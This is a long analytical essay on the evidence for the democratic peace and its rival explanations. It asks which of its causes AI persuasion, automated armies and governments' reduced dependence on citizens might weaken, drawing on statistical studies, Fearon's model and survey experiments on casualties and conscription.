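# Democratic peace and artificial intelligence: which causes of peace between democracies would persuasion, automated armies and less dependence on citizens weaken or strengthen?

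## What the democratic peace finding says and how well it is supported

The democratic peace is the finding that democracies very rarely fight wars against each other. Political scientists have tested it since the 1960s, mostly with statistics on pairs of states. In 1989 the political scientist Jack Levy wrote that the absence of such wars "comes as close as anything we have to an empirical law". Scientific American's *Perpetual Peace* quotes him and lists exceptions that sceptics offer, including the War of 1812, the American Civil War and the wars between India and Pakistan. Most researchers accept the correlation but, as Chiba and Gartzke observed in 2021, they still disagree about what causes it. That disagreement matters for predicting whether the peace will last.

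The term "democratic peace" covers several claims that people often confuse. The dyadic claim, given above, is about pairs of democracies, and nearly all the good evidence is for this claim. The monadic claim is that democracies are more peaceful towards all states, and the evidence for it is weak. Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez (2018), in *An Interactive Model of the Democratic Peace*, conclude from earlier studies that democracies go to war about as often as other states do. *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a literature review by Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab, reports that Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali studied the years 1816 to 1976 and found that democracies started and joined disputes as readily as other states, but were less likely to escalate them.

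The systemic claim is that a world with more democracies has fewer wars. *The Case for Democracy*, a policy brief from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, states without qualification that fewer democracies will mean more wars. This does not follow from the dyadic claim, because the spread of democracy can also increase the number of mixed pairs, in which only one state is a democracy. In a world of 100 states, 10 democracies make 45 democratic pairs and 900 mixed ones, while 50 democracies make 1,225 democratic pairs and 2,500 mixed ones. If mixed pairs are the dangerous ones, the spread of democracy makes the world more dangerous for quite a while before it makes it safer. Maoz and Abdolali found that periods with a larger share of democratic pairs had more conflicts but fewer wars.

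None of these claims implies that today's democracies will remain democracies. If one of two friendly democracies became an autocracy and then attacked the other, the war would not contradict the finding. V-Dem's researchers give India as a current example. They now class it as an electoral autocracy, and they estimate that the odds of a militarised dispute between India and Pakistan are three times what they were ten years earlier.

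### Democracies, wars and disputes as datasets define them

For decades nearly every test used one measure of democracy, the Polity dataset, which scores each state for each year since 1800 on a scale of democracy and a scale of autocracy. Researchers usually subtract one score from the other and call a state a democracy if the result clears some cut-off, but they have never agreed on the cut-off. Altman and colleagues cite a count of at least 18 ways of classifying states with Polity. They also note that an early version of Polity classed Spain as a democracy in 1898, while another well-known list counts it as one only from 1978. The Spanish-American War is therefore a war between democracies according to the first source but not the second.

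V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, is the newer alternative. It aims to have at least five experts answer each question about a country, and it combines their answers with a statistical model. Its electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and draws on freedom of association, suffrage, free elections, an elected executive and freedom of expression. Half of the index is a weighted average of those five parts, and the other half is their product. The product is included so that a country with a lively press but no free elections gets zero for that half.

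War usually means a conflict between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, the threshold used by the Correlates of War project, which supplies most of the data. Such wars are so rare that many studies instead count militarised disputes, which are threats, displays or uses of force by one state against another, including those far short of war. There are roughly 30 disputes for each war. However, pairs of states with no dispute can have very different relationships. Altman and colleagues quote a complaint by the political scientist Gary Goertz that this category groups the United States and Canada with India and Pakistan in a quiet year, and with Chile and Cameroon, which have hardly anything to do with each other.

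The unit of all these statistics is the dyad-year, one pair of states observed for one year. Altman and colleagues' data for 1900 to 2000 cover 606,056 dyad-years, and the two states were at war in 583 of them, or about one in 1,040.

### From Kant to Babst and Doyle

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a world of constitutional republics could end war, partly because the citizens who would bear the burdens of a war would also have to agree to it. He thought republican government was only one of several conditions for peace. Thomas Paine had made a stronger claim for republics in 1776, and Alexis de Tocqueville later thought democratic nations were less inclined to war. The first quantitative study appeared in 1964.

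Dean Babst, a criminologist at Wisconsin's Department of Public Welfare, was the first person to count wars between democracies. In *Elective Governments*, Babst (1964) went through the 116 major wars between 1789 and 1941 that the political scientist Quincy Wright had listed in *A Study of War*, and found none between independent states with freely elected governments. He counted a government as freely elected if voters chose the legislature from at least two real alternatives, if that legislature or the voters chose the executive, and if there was a secret ballot and some freedom of speech and press.

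Babst's finding depends partly on his definition. Britain in 1812 doesn't meet it because the king still picked the prime minister, and the Confederacy doesn't because it was not yet independent. Finland is the hardest case. It had an elected government and fought on Germany's side in the Second World War, but Babst excluded it because he judged that it had lost its independence to Germany before December 1941. Each of these rulings is defensible, and each removes a possible exception to the finding.

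The paper appeared in a small sociology journal and attracted little notice. In 1976 Melvin Small and David Singer, the latter a founder of the Correlates of War project, replied that democracies had not fought each other apart from two marginal cases, but denied that the absence of wars was statistically significant. Michael Doyle made the idea famous with a 1983 paper that went back to Kant. He studied liberal regimes, which he defined as having private property and markets, sovereignty, citizens with legal rights, and representative government. His voting threshold was low, at 30 per cent of adult men, and he was more tolerant of powerful kings than most later researchers. Many later studies also require a democracy to be a few years old, because several of the doubtful cases involve very young ones.

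### How much "zero wars" can prove

Small and Singer had a point, because a small group of democracies could more likely than not go fifty years without fighting each other even if democracy made no difference. Five democracies that existed throughout a fifty-year stretch of the nineteenth century would form 10 pairs, giving 500 dyad-years in which they might have fought. At the twentieth century's rate of one war in 1,040 dyad-years, the expected number of wars is about 0.48, and the chance of no war at all is 62 per cent.

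The evidence looks far stronger after 1945, but its strength depends heavily on how many wars one would otherwise have expected. Thirty democracies form 435 pairs, which gives 21,750 dyad-years over fifty years. At a rate of one war per 1,040 dyad-years, about 21 wars would be expected, and having none would be astonishing. But that rate includes the two world wars, in which a single conflict put dozens of pairs at war at once, and many of the 435 pairs are on different continents. If the rate is cut to a tenth to allow for this, the expected number falls to 2.1, and the chance of having none is 12 per cent.

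Babst tried to overcome the shortage of cases by using the two world wars. The first involved 33 independent countries, and 72 of the 528 possible pairs (14 per cent) were at war. Ten of the countries had elective governments, and none of their 45 pairs fought each other. In the second, 103 of 1,326 pairs were at war, including none of the 91 elective pairs. He reported both differences as significant at the 1 per cent level.

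If each pair of countries had decided separately whether to fight, the chance that none of the 45 pairs of elective countries would fight was about 1 in 700. But countries join alliances instead of deciding pair by pair. Only four of the 33 countries were Central Powers, and all four had non-elective governments. If four countries were picked at random from the 23 non-elective and 10 elective ones, all four would be non-elective about 22 per cent of the time. The First World War therefore provides almost no evidence for the democratic peace when countries are counted by alliance.

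Like Babst, most of the modern literature treats pairs of countries as if they were separate, though it adds various statistical corrections. The best-known dissent comes from Skyler Cranmer and colleagues, who modelled 52 years of conflict as a network in which each pair's behaviour can depend on everyone else's. PsyPost reported that they found trade and membership of international organisations did much to keep the peace, while joint democracy did little. But if democracies trade more and join more organisations *because* they are democracies, the model is crediting trade and organisations with part of democracy's effect, and has not refuted it. This reply would need evidence that democracy causes the extra trade and membership.

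### Does the result depend on the measure of democracy?

If definitions can determine the outcome in single cases, they might determine the whole result. To test this, Altman and colleagues used V-Dem's continuous index instead of a cut-off, and described each pair of states by the average of their two scores and the gap between them. A pair scoring 1.0 and 0.8 has an average of 0.9 and a gap of 0.2, while a pair scoring 0.75 and 0.05 has an average of 0.4 and a gap of 0.7.

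The average and the gap help separate two theories that a yes-or-no classification mixes up. One is that democracy itself restrains states, in which case the average should matter. The other is that similar regimes, whether democracies or autocracies, leave each other alone, in which case only the gap should matter. Scott Bennett found some support for the similarity theory in an earlier study. Pairs of autocracies were 35 per cent less likely than mixed pairs to come into conflict, and pairs of democracies were 55 per cent less likely. For wars alone, democratic pairs were 82 per cent less likely than autocratic pairs to fight.

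In the 2018 working paper, pairs of states with a higher average level of democracy had fewer wars, and pairs with a larger gap between their levels had more. The pattern also held when conflict was measured on a five-step scale of disputes or a finer scale with 22 kinds of act. The published version, *An interactive model of democratic peace* (Altman, Rojas-de-Galarreta and Urdinez, 2021), looks at disputes that killed people. It still finds fewer of them among pairs with a high average, but it also finds that unlike regimes can live in peace if their average is high enough, and that similarity alone does not prevent deadly disputes. In *Checking In On Democratic Peace*, Ratner reports that the data covered more than 33,000 dyad-years of neighbouring states, that clear autocracies also seldom fought each other, and that similarity made almost no difference for half-democratic pairs in the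 middle of the scale.

This tests every cut-off on one index, so Ratner slightly overstates its scope by calling it a test of every definition of democracy. Still, the cut-off was the part most open to abuse. Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell (2020), in *Civil Society and the Democratic Peace*, took a complementary approach and split democracy into three restraints on leaders: elections, checks by other branches of government, and pressure from an active civil society. Civil society was the strongest and most consistent predictor of peace between two states.

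The two most awkward cases for Altman and colleagues are the wars with the highest average democracy scores, Poland against Lithuania in 1920 and Turkey against Cyprus in 1974. They answer that a fairly high score does not make a state a full democracy. That may be right about Poland in 1920, but the same reply could be given whenever two democracies fight, and the more often it is used, the less we learn from the finding.

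### Imai and Lo's test for hidden causes

A correlation between democracy and peace that holds under every measure of democracy may still be spurious. A third factor, called a confounder, could both make states democratic and keep them from fighting. Wealth is an obvious candidate. Researchers usually respond by adding wealth to the statistical model, then trade, then alliances, but this never settles the argument because a critic can always name a factor that nobody has measured.

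Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, ask how strong an unknown confounder would need to be to create the entire association by itself. The method comes from the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers, and in 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that any hidden trait responsible for the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

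For war the reasoning goes like this.

1. Compare the rate of war in democratic pairs with the rate in all other pairs. On one standard coding of democracy, the other pairs fight about 47 times as often.
2. Suppose that democracy does nothing, and that some hidden condition does everything. Make it as powerful as possible: only pairs with this condition ever fight.
3. The rate of war in any group is now proportional to the share of its pairs that have the condition. To get a 47-fold difference in war, that share must differ 47-fold as well.
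4. If the condition is less powerful than that, so that some pairs without it fight too, the imbalance has to be larger still. The condition must also raise the risk of war at least 47-fold.

Imai and Lo calculate that a confounder would have to be 47 times more prevalent in democratic pairs than in others to explain away the democratic peace. They call the finding at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer. The known candidates differ far less between the two groups. The prevalence of great-power protection for either member differs by a factor of about two to three and a half, depending on the measure of democracy. Wealth differs by a factor of four or five on some codings, but by itself it hardly predicts disputes.

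This is the best single piece of evidence that the pattern isn't caused by some overlooked variable. It has limits, a few of which are easy to miss.

The figure of 47 applies to a condition that allows war to happen. If a factor that prevents war is present in 99 per cent of democratic pairs and half of other pairs, it is only about twice as common among democratic pairs, but its absence is fifty times rarer among them. If it prevents war completely, it could account for the whole gap. The figure of 47 therefore understates how well a peacemaking factor shared by nearly all democratic pairs could explain the finding. It would still have to meet the demanding requirement of being nearly universal among those pairs and preventing war almost without fail.

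The number also rests on very few events. In data from 1950 to 1992, three of four codings of democracy show no wars between democracies, which makes the ratio infinite. The ratio is 47 on the fourth because that coding includes some war between democracies in the 1970s, presumably the Turkish invasion of Cyprus. If it includes only one such war, a second would have halved the ratio. The figure of 47 applies only to wars. For militarised disputes of every kind, the ratio is between 2.1 and 2.6, which a confounder of ordinary strength could produce. Wealth is a strong enough confounder to do so in North America, as is trade in the Middle East. On one coding, democratic pairs in Africa and the Middle East had more disputes than other pairs.

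Several moderate factors could together explain the correlation between democracy and peace even if none could alone, and testing them one by one will not reveal this. The method also does not address the possibility that peace causes democracy. Even a very solid correlation does not show which part of democracy is responsible for peace.

### The rival explanations and the replies to them

In 2007 Erik Gartzke argued that economic conditions explain the peace between democracies, a theory known as the capitalist peace. In rich countries, he argued, wealth consists of skills, firms and credit, which an invading army cannot easily seize, and open financial markets give governments ways to settle disputes without force. Rich, financially open states with similar interests also tend to be democracies, so on his account the peace is wrongly attributed to democracy. Imai and Lo tested Gartzke's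 own variables and found that, over the whole period, none was strong enough to explain away the democratic peace.

The political scientist Michael Mousseau made the related argument that the real cause is an economy in which people deal with strangers by contract, which he measured by spending on life insurance. According to PoliSciData's *Democratic Peace Holds After Correcting Data and Imputation Errors*, Allan Dafoe, John Oneal and Bruce Russett rechecked the data in 2013 and found a miscoded outcome variable and, worse, that statistical imputation had filled in more than 90 per cent of the values for the key economic measure. They then ran 144 versions of the model with life insurance included and still found a democratic peace. They also answered Gartzke and Alex Weisiger, who had argued that the effect fades as democracies become common. In the corrected data, pairs of democracies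 became more peaceful as their share of the world grew after 1816.

The territorial peace argument is harder to dismiss. Douglas Gibler and others argue that peace produces democracy, because settled borders come first. A state with a hostile neighbour and a disputed frontier keeps a large army and concentrates power to command it, which hinders democracy. Where borders are settled, democracy can grow, and neighbours have already lost their most common reason to fight. Gibler and Andrew Owsiak reported in 2017 that democracies are no better than other states at settling border disputes peacefully, which is what one would expect if borders were settled before states became democratic and for reasons other than democracy.

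The standard reply is that the correlation survives when researchers control for borders, as Hegre and colleagues report for their own result. Gibler and Nieman, in *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, object to this reply. They argue that if a state's circumstances partly produce its democracy, a model should not treat democracy as one more separate variable. In their work on alliances, democracies no longer look like more reliable allies once the model includes how the state developed. Of the rival explanations, the one based on borders seems to me the least fully answered, at least for neighbours. It explains less about distant great powers, which share no border but can still fight.

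The remaining rival explanation is that alliances and American power kept the peace. After 1945 most established democracies belonged to one camp, faced a common enemy and lived under American protection, and allies seldom fight. In Altman and colleagues' 2018 model, the odds of war between allies were about a ninth of those for other pairs. The average level of democracy still mattered after accounting for alliances, and Imai and Lo found great-power protection too weak to explain the pattern. Christopher Layne made a similar argument from history, using four crises in which democracies came close to war to argue that power and interest had held them back. American protection is hard to rule out because the years with enough democracies to make "zero wars" impressive are mostly the years of American predominance, and protection by one power is the kind of nearly universal factor that the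 figure of 47 is least useful for excluding. Only a long period with many democracies and a weaker United States would separate the two explanations.

Recent work has mostly studied how people see other countries and has added little to the count of wars. *The Ideological Peace*, a preprint that combines four survey experiments in two countries with data on militarised disputes, finds that people in democracies are especially reluctant to fight a state that shares both their form of government and their left or right political leaning. In *Racialization of the democratic peace in foundational embedding models*, Kim (2026) repeated an earlier analysis of how race affects the idea of a fellow democracy, using newer language models that turn words into numbers, and got results that agree with the original. The Stanford review concludes that democracy is a primary cause of the peace but leaves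 the mechanism unsettled. That seems a fair reading for wars, but the case is weaker for lesser disputes.

Three changes could now disturb whatever it is about democracy that keeps democracies at peace with each other. AI systems can argue individually with enormous numbers of voters, which may change what citizens want from their leaders and what they blame them for. Unmanned systems and automated weapons let a government use force while putting fewer of its own people in danger. A state that gets its revenue, administration and military strength from machines depends less on its citizens' taxes, labour and consent.

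## What it would take for the finding to hold under AI

A historical pattern carries over into new conditions only if its causes do. Before railways and ice, people who lived far from the sea ate little fresh fish because it spoiled on the way. This pattern held for centuries, then ended within decades once fish could arrive fresh. Anyone who knew the cause could have predicted the change, but more data on past diets would not have revealed it.

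The record of peace between democracies comes from a period when wars needed large numbers of soldiers, governments needed taxpayers, and people did nearly all the political persuading. Imai and Lo's test makes it unlikely that the pattern is a statistical accident, but it does not show which of those conditions the peace depends on. Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005) point out in *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace* that a theory in social science describes a tendency under certain assumptions, and a careful theorist hesitates to predict where those assumptions may fail.

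The pessimist's argument about AI runs like this:

1. Some mechanism produces the peace between democracies. Suppose it is that citizens hold their leaders back from costly wars.
2. The mechanism works through a particular condition, such as the risk to citizens who serve as soldiers.
3. AI removes the condition, because machines do the fighting.
4. Nothing else is enough to keep the peace.

If all four premises are true, the peace weakens. The same argument can be made with other mechanisms. For example, the condition could be voters' independent judgement, and AI persuasion could be what removes it. All four premises are open to doubt, and political scientists have disputed the first most.

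### Do norms or accountability produce the peace?

Rosato (2003), in *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory*, accepted that democracies are at peace with each other but rejected every mechanism he examined. He concluded that democracies do not trust and respect each other when their interests clash, as they should if they applied their domestic habits of compromise abroad. He found little sign that accountability makes elected leaders answer to voters and interest groups that want peace, or makes it hard for them to mobilise quickly or attack by surprise. He also doubted that open politics reliably reveals a government's resolve, meaning its willingness to accept losses rather than give way. He attributed the peace to American power, exercised mainly through NATO.

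This is awkward for the pessimist. If accountability never produced the peace, AI cannot end the peace by weakening accountability.

The *American Political Science Review*, which had published Rosato's article, printed three replies in 2005. In one, Slantchev and colleagues objected that Rosato treated each mechanism as if it had to work every time. On their definition, a factor causes peace if peace is more likely with it than without it, holding other independent causes fixed, so a few counterexamples cannot refute a causal claim. If democracies signalled their intentions credibly in only 50 of 500 crises, the theory would still explain those 50. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a mechanism that works in a tenth of crises cannot explain a near-total absence of war. Either some mechanism is much stronger than that or several are at work.

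Their second objection was about selection. Rosato had used data on what happened to leaders after wars to test whether democracies are more likely to punish a leader who loses. Democracies had removed losing leaders at a high rate, but the data contained only four such leaders, which he thought too few to support a conclusion. Slantchev and colleagues replied that a leader who fears punishment will avoid wars he expects to lose, so the theory predicts few losing democrats. They called the evidence overwhelming, which goes too far, because democracies would also lose few wars if they were simply richer or better armed, and four cases can't tell these explanations apart.

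Kinsella (2005), in *No Rest for the Democratic Peace*, argued that Rosato had missed the theory's dyadic logic. The theory is about how democracies treat each other, so in Kinsella's view their bad behaviour towards autocracies counts for little against it. Doyle (2005), in *Three Pillars of the Liberal Peace*, objected to Rosato taking the mechanisms one at a time. For Doyle, representative government, a commitment to human rights and ties across borders produce peace "together and only together". In *Explaining the Democratic Peace* (2005), Rosato maintained that none of his critics had cast serious doubt on his argument.

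The replies show that Rosato did not refute the mechanisms, but they don't establish any one of them, and the pessimist's argument depends on a particular mechanism being true. The evidence also goes against the NATO explanation. Slantchev and colleagues report that adding joint NATO membership to standard statistical models leaves the effect of democracy unchanged. Austria and Switzerland have stayed at peace outside NATO, while Greece and Turkey have had violent conflict as members.

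### Why spare democracies and fight autocracies?

Any proposed mechanism has to explain why democracies rarely fight each other but still fight autocracies. Williams (2026), in *The Democratic Peace*, a textbook chapter, shows this contrast in data on which state started each confrontation between 1816 and 2014. The more democratic a state was, the less likely it was to start a confrontation with a very democratic target and the more likely it was to start one with a very undemocratic target. Undemocratic states also attacked each other less than they attacked democracies, which most theories of the democratic peace don't explain. *Rivalries and the Democratic Peace in the Major Power Subsystem* similarly finds that, among major powers from 1816 to 1992, mixed pairs had more conflict than pairs of democracies or pairs of autocracies. It also cautions against overstating the role of regime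 type, because a history of rivalry predicted conflict better.

The best-known mechanism fails this test in its simple form. Doyle's essay *Liberal internationalism* sets out the old liberal claim that wars become impossible once the citizens who bear their burdens elect the government, and then questions it. As Fearon (2008) explains in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, a government that loses more by fighting should be less willing to fight anyone, not only other democracies.

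If the higher costs of war for democratic governments were the only cause of the democratic peace, pairs of democracies would fight least because both governments hold back, mixed pairs would fight more, and pairs of autocracies would fight most. Fearon notes that one study found some evidence of this order for 1960 to 1980, but that most studies find mixed pairs at least as prone to conflict as autocratic ones. Higher costs may well add to the restraint between democracies, but they can't explain why democracies are peaceful toward each other in particular, so lowering those costs need not end that peace.

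### Fearon's model of cheap and costly wars

Fearon's mechanism depends instead on what a government would do with conquered land. In the model, two states of equal size each decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. War permanently destroys part of both countries' income, and the winner takes the loser's territory. A victorious autocrat can tax twice as many people as before. A full democracy, in Fearon's sense, gives conquered people the same rights as its own citizens, so its original citizens gain no income from ruling them.

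When two full democracies are at peace and unarmed, a citizen of either keeps her whole income, which we can call 1. If war destroys 20 per cent of income, she ends up with 0.8, whichever side wins. If AI reduced that loss to 1 per cent, she would end up with 0.99, which is still less than 1. Peace without arms is therefore stable as long as war destroys any income at all.

Cost matters a great deal between a democracy and an autocracy. The dictator would profit from conquest, so the democracy has to pay for an army to deter him. It could stop paying if it conquered his country and made it democratic, so it will compare the cost of one war with the cost of deterring him forever.

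Suppose, in Fearon's equations, that the highest possible tax rate is 30 per cent, each side's chance of victory equals its share of all arms, and people dislike risk moderately (their utility is the square root of their income).

- **War destroys 20 per cent of income.** The democracy can deter a dictator who keeps no army by spending about 8 per cent of its income on arms. Attacking him would cost it 20 per cent, so peace holds.
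- **War destroys 5 per cent of income.** Deterrence now costs at least 11 per cent. Attacking is cheaper, and no combination of arms on the two sides will keep the peace.

In the model, peace is harder to keep when countries lose less by fighting. Conquest becomes more profitable for the dictator, which makes him harder to deter, and the democracy loses less by striking first. Weapons that favour the attacker also make peace harder to keep. If AI reduces the losses from war, we should expect more wars between democracies and autocracies and among autocracies, but still none between full democracies.

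That result is reassuring only as long as democracies keep their commitment to equal rights. Fearon also considers "colonialist" democracies, which hold elections at home but would exploit the people they conquer. At a 30 per cent tax rate, an unarmed peace between two such democracies becomes impossible if war destroys less than about 23 per cent of income. Wars that destroy little are therefore a danger between democracies too, if their citizens are willing to live off foreigners. Even with equal rights for everybody, a poor democracy might gain by conquering a rich one and sharing out its tax revenue.

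The main model also covers only quarrels over territory and the cost of arms. When Fearon adds another disputed issue and uncertainty about how much the other side cares about it, a government that would suffer less from war is readier to risk fighting by demanding more. This version treats all kinds of government alike, so two democracies with a serious dispute would have less protection from war than the main model suggests.

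Fearon acknowledges that his model fits the historical record imperfectly. In the model, a democracy and an autocracy are certain to fight only if war costs very little compared with the highest possible tax, yet real democracies and autocracies have fought often. He is also unsure that democracy causes the peace. If it did, pairs of states should become more peaceful once both are democratic, but he reports that this pattern is absent from the data since 1945 and fragile in the data going back to the nineteenth century. These comparisons provide limited evidence, because most pairs of states never fight, either before or after both become democratic. Still, the results should trouble anyone who relies on the first premise.

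### Does AI remove the costs that matter?

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that machine learning already lets weapons replace soldiers in many battlefield roles, and that war becomes politically easier because fewer soldiers are put at risk. The political part of this argument assumes that voters object to war mainly because their own soldiers die. Voters may also object to the taxes, the damage at home, the deaths of foreigners or the danger of escalation, and replacing soldiers with machines does not remove any of these.

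Fearon's model involves a different cost, lost income, and replacing soldiers with robots does nothing to protect the ports and power stations that income depends on. AI most plausibly removes the cost of war for a strong state attacking a weak one that can't hit back. Two well-armed democracies could still wreck each other's cities even if all their weapons were uncrewed. So AI probably lowers the cost of war least for the pairs of states that the democratic peace is about.

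### When several causes are each enough

The last premise, that nothing else suffices, may be the weakest. Peace between two democracies could be overdetermined, meaning that several causes are present and each would be enough on its own. If so, the peace would survive the loss of any one of them.

Suppose a group of democracies would fight 20 wars with each other in fifty years if nothing restrained them, and three independent mechanisms each prevent 90 per cent of the wars that the others fail to prevent. The expected number of wars is then 0.02. If AI disables one mechanism, the expected number rises tenfold to 0.2, but there is still an 82 per cent chance of no war in fifty years. If it disables two, the expected number rises to 2 and the chance of no war falls to 14 per cent.

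People probably wouldn't notice the first loss of protection. They would see that armies had been automated and peace had continued, and might conclude that the risk to soldiers had never mattered, even though the peace had lost a third of its protection and now depended on the rest.

On Doyle's account, by contrast, representation, rights and cross-border ties bring peace only in combination, so losing any one of them would be enough to end it. In the example, the expected number of wars would rise from almost none to 20. The historical record fits both accounts because established democracies have usually had all three.

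There is some evidence that the three restraints Hegre and colleagues compared contribute separately and unequally to peace. Civil society was the strongest, but according to Lund University's summary of their study, checks by other branches of government still mattered, and earlier work had somewhat overstated the independent role of elections. By contrast, if any one restraint were enough by itself, none should make much difference while the others were in place, and if they worked only in combination, none should predict peace by itself. The three restraints tend to occur together, though, which makes their effects hard to separate.

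Having more causes of peace than necessary helps only if they don't all depend on the same thing. The mechanisms in the example fail independently, but a government that no longer needed its citizens' labour or taxes might be able to ignore voters, protesters and courts all at once. AI persuasion could also reach both the electorate and the civil society groups that are supposed to inform it. The optimist's case therefore requires at least one cause that is enough to keep the peace by itself and that AI doesn't weaken. The commitment to equal rights in Fearon's account is a candidate because it doesn't depend on soldiers being at risk. It does, however, depend on citizens who hold it and can make their government respect it.

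### Three ways of failing

People who say that AI threatens the democratic peace may have any of three outcomes in mind.

**Democracies fight autocracies more often.** Fearon's model predicts this if countries lose little by fighting. Sauer and Schörnig (2012) argue in *Killer drones* that the same democratic interests and norms can produce both peace and belligerence, and that unmanned weapons may make democracies more prone to war. Such wars could kill a great many people without contradicting the dyadic finding that democracies rarely fight each other. They would count against the monadic claim that democracies are more peaceful in general, which was already weak.

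Only wars between democracies would contradict the finding itself. In Fearon's main model, reducing the losses from war is not enough to cause such a war. Two democracies would also need something to fight over, and whatever now makes them treat each other differently from how they treat autocracies would have to stop working.

**States cease to be democracies.** The finding could then remain true while applying to fewer and fewer countries. If ten of thirty democracies became autocracies, the number of democratic pairs would fall by 56 per cent, from 435 to 190. Of the 245 pairs lost, 200 would become pairs of one democracy and one autocracy, which have the worst record of conflict among major powers.

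The last two outcomes may be hard to tell apart in practice. A state could still hold elections and get a fairly good democracy score after its government had stopped depending on what citizens want. If it then attacked another democracy, some researchers would count the attack as the first clear exception to the democratic peace, and others would reply that the attacker had not really been a democracy for years.

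## Citizens who bear the costs of war, and armies that need fewer of them

Kant wrote that if the people who decide on a war also have to bear its costs, "they would be very cautious in commencing such a poor game". He named four costs: fighting in person, paying for the war from their own resources, repairing the devastation, and living afterwards with a heavy national debt. The German political scientist Ernst-Otto Czempiel took this to mean that war would vanish once governments needed their citizens' consent. Sauer and Schörnig reply that a cautious person weighs costs against benefits and sometimes goes ahead. Their reading fits Kant's words better. Citizens will hold back from wars that cost them too much, but they may well support the others.

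The restraint therefore depends on how heavily war burdens citizens, and it weakens if somebody else bears those burdens. Machines reduce only one of the burdens Kant lists, the need to fight in person, and they may raise taxes. Russia and Ukraine have used unmanned systems far more than the sides in any earlier war, but their war has still killed enormous numbers of soldiers. How much automation increases citizens' willingness to go to war depends on how much of their caution comes from the danger to soldiers.

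Polls from the Vietnam War suggest that Americans worried more about casualties than about money. Caverley's *Democratic Militarism* (2014) cites a 1967 Harris poll that asked Americans what troubled them personally about the war. Casualties or killing came up in 31 per cent of answers and rising cost in 7 per cent. By March 1968, after the heavy American losses of the Tet offensive, 44 per cent mentioned American casualties, and still only 7 per cent mentioned money. Yet only 9 per cent knew somebody who had died there, and people who felt that the war had affected their own lives were more likely to blame inflation than casualties. Many Americans seem to have felt the war through prices but worried about the deaths of people they had never met. Kant wrote about self-interest, but concern for compatriots may also restrain voters, and an army of machines would remove both reasons for restraint.

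### Do casualties and conscription lower support for war?

Walsh and Schulzke (2018) point out in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that American support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as military deaths rose. This pattern alone doesn't show that the deaths turned people against the wars, because expense and disappointment also accumulated over time.

In Sauer and Schörnig's summary of the research, democratic publics tolerate heavy losses in wars of national survival and far fewer in "wars of choice", such as humanitarian interventions. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler studied casualties and American opinion during the Iraq war in *Success Matters* (2006). Sauer and Schörnig conclude from it that further deaths reduce support for a government when people think them unnecessary or in vain. If that is right, removing the deaths makes the most difference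 to optional and doubtful wars, which are the ones that caution is supposed to prevent. Voters would support wars they consider vital and winnable even with the deaths.

Politicians may fear casualties more than voters do. Gelpi and his colleagues found only mixed evidence that the public is "casualty phobic", but they found, as Walsh and Schulzke report, that policymakers firmly believe it is. Two incidents over Bosnia in 1995 help to explain this belief. An American pilot, Scott O'Grady, went down and spent six days evading capture, and his ordeal and rescue became a major media event. Hardly anyone noticed when a Predator drone went down there that August. Fear of casualties restrains a leader equally whether or not it is exaggerated, and sending a drone instead of a pilot removes that fear.

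Conscription allows a cleaner test, because an experimenter can tell some people that a war will involve a draft and others that it won't. Horowitz and Levendusky (2011), in *Drafting Support for War*, ran such an experiment on the American public and found strong evidence that conscription lowers mass support for war. The result held when they repeated the test. In other surveys, much of the drop came from the people most likely to be drafted and from their parents, as Kant's argument predicts.

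Some opposition to war seems to come from a sense that the wrong people are dying in it. In *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, Kriner and Shen asked Americans about defending South Korea. Being told that the draft would return significantly lowered support among Democrats, but by less if they were also told that it would share the sacrifice more equally. Republicans reacted to neither piece of information. In another of their experiments, which Peace Science Digest describes, the draft lowered support in both parties, and the promise of equal sacrifice again raised support only among Democrats. If people cared only about their own families, a fairer draft should have worried better-off people more. A war fought without soldiers would remove the objection about fairness too.

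Governments also seem to pay attention to who bears the risk of war. Until late 1969 the American draft was selective, and Atkinson and colleagues find that death rates in Vietnam were 32 per cent higher for electorally uncompetitive counties than for competitive ones. A lottery then made it impossible to shield voters in competitive counties. Deaths fell sharply and the gap closed. The overall fall is hard to credit to the lottery, because American troops had begun to withdraw some months earlier, but without the lottery it is harder to explain why the gap closed.

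### Do conscript armies restrain governments?

If a draft makes voters less willing to fight, governments with conscript armies should start fewer conflicts. Margulies (2024), in *Drafting restraint*, tested this with data on 177 states between 1816 and 2011. He counted the militarised disputes that each state started each year, and separately counted those in which it used force. He controlled for regime type, number of neighbours, recent wars, alliances and military strength. In his main models, conscription had no restraining effect, and states with a larger share of their population in uniform started more disputes. Among democracies alone, conscription was associated with more disputes.

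In one of his models, the United States in 2011 has a 22 per cent chance of starting a dispute that involves force. With conscripts instead of volunteers, the chance is 24.5 per cent. Both estimates have a margin of about twelve points either way, so they are no evidence of a difference.

A draft would change opinions but not behaviour partly because real drafts reach fewer people than the word suggests. Denmark conscripts about 6.5 per cent of the men in each age group. Fewer than a fifth of the draft-age Americans who served between 1964 and 1973 were draftees, and more than 57 per cent of eligible men legally avoided service. A survey respondent who reads "draft" may imagine her own son being drafted, but a government can exempt the families most able to make trouble for it.

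Countries with dangerous neighbours tend both to keep large conscript armies and to get into fights. As Margulies acknowledges, this makes any restraining effect harder to see, so his result doesn't prove that there is none. Many militarised disputes also involve no deaths and so give voters little to object to. Still, anyone who wants to predict wars from survey experiments has to explain why the best-known effect in those experiments doesn't show up in two centuries of data.

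The one earlier study to find less conflict with conscription, by Seung-Whan Choi and Patrick James, reported that war was less likely between two countries that both conscripted. Margulies objects that a restraint that comes from a country's own voters should apply against every opponent, whether or not that opponent conscripts. Fearon made the same objection to the simple cost explanation of the democratic peace. Margulies thinks it more likely that two conscripting states deter each other, because each can see that the other is ready for a long war.

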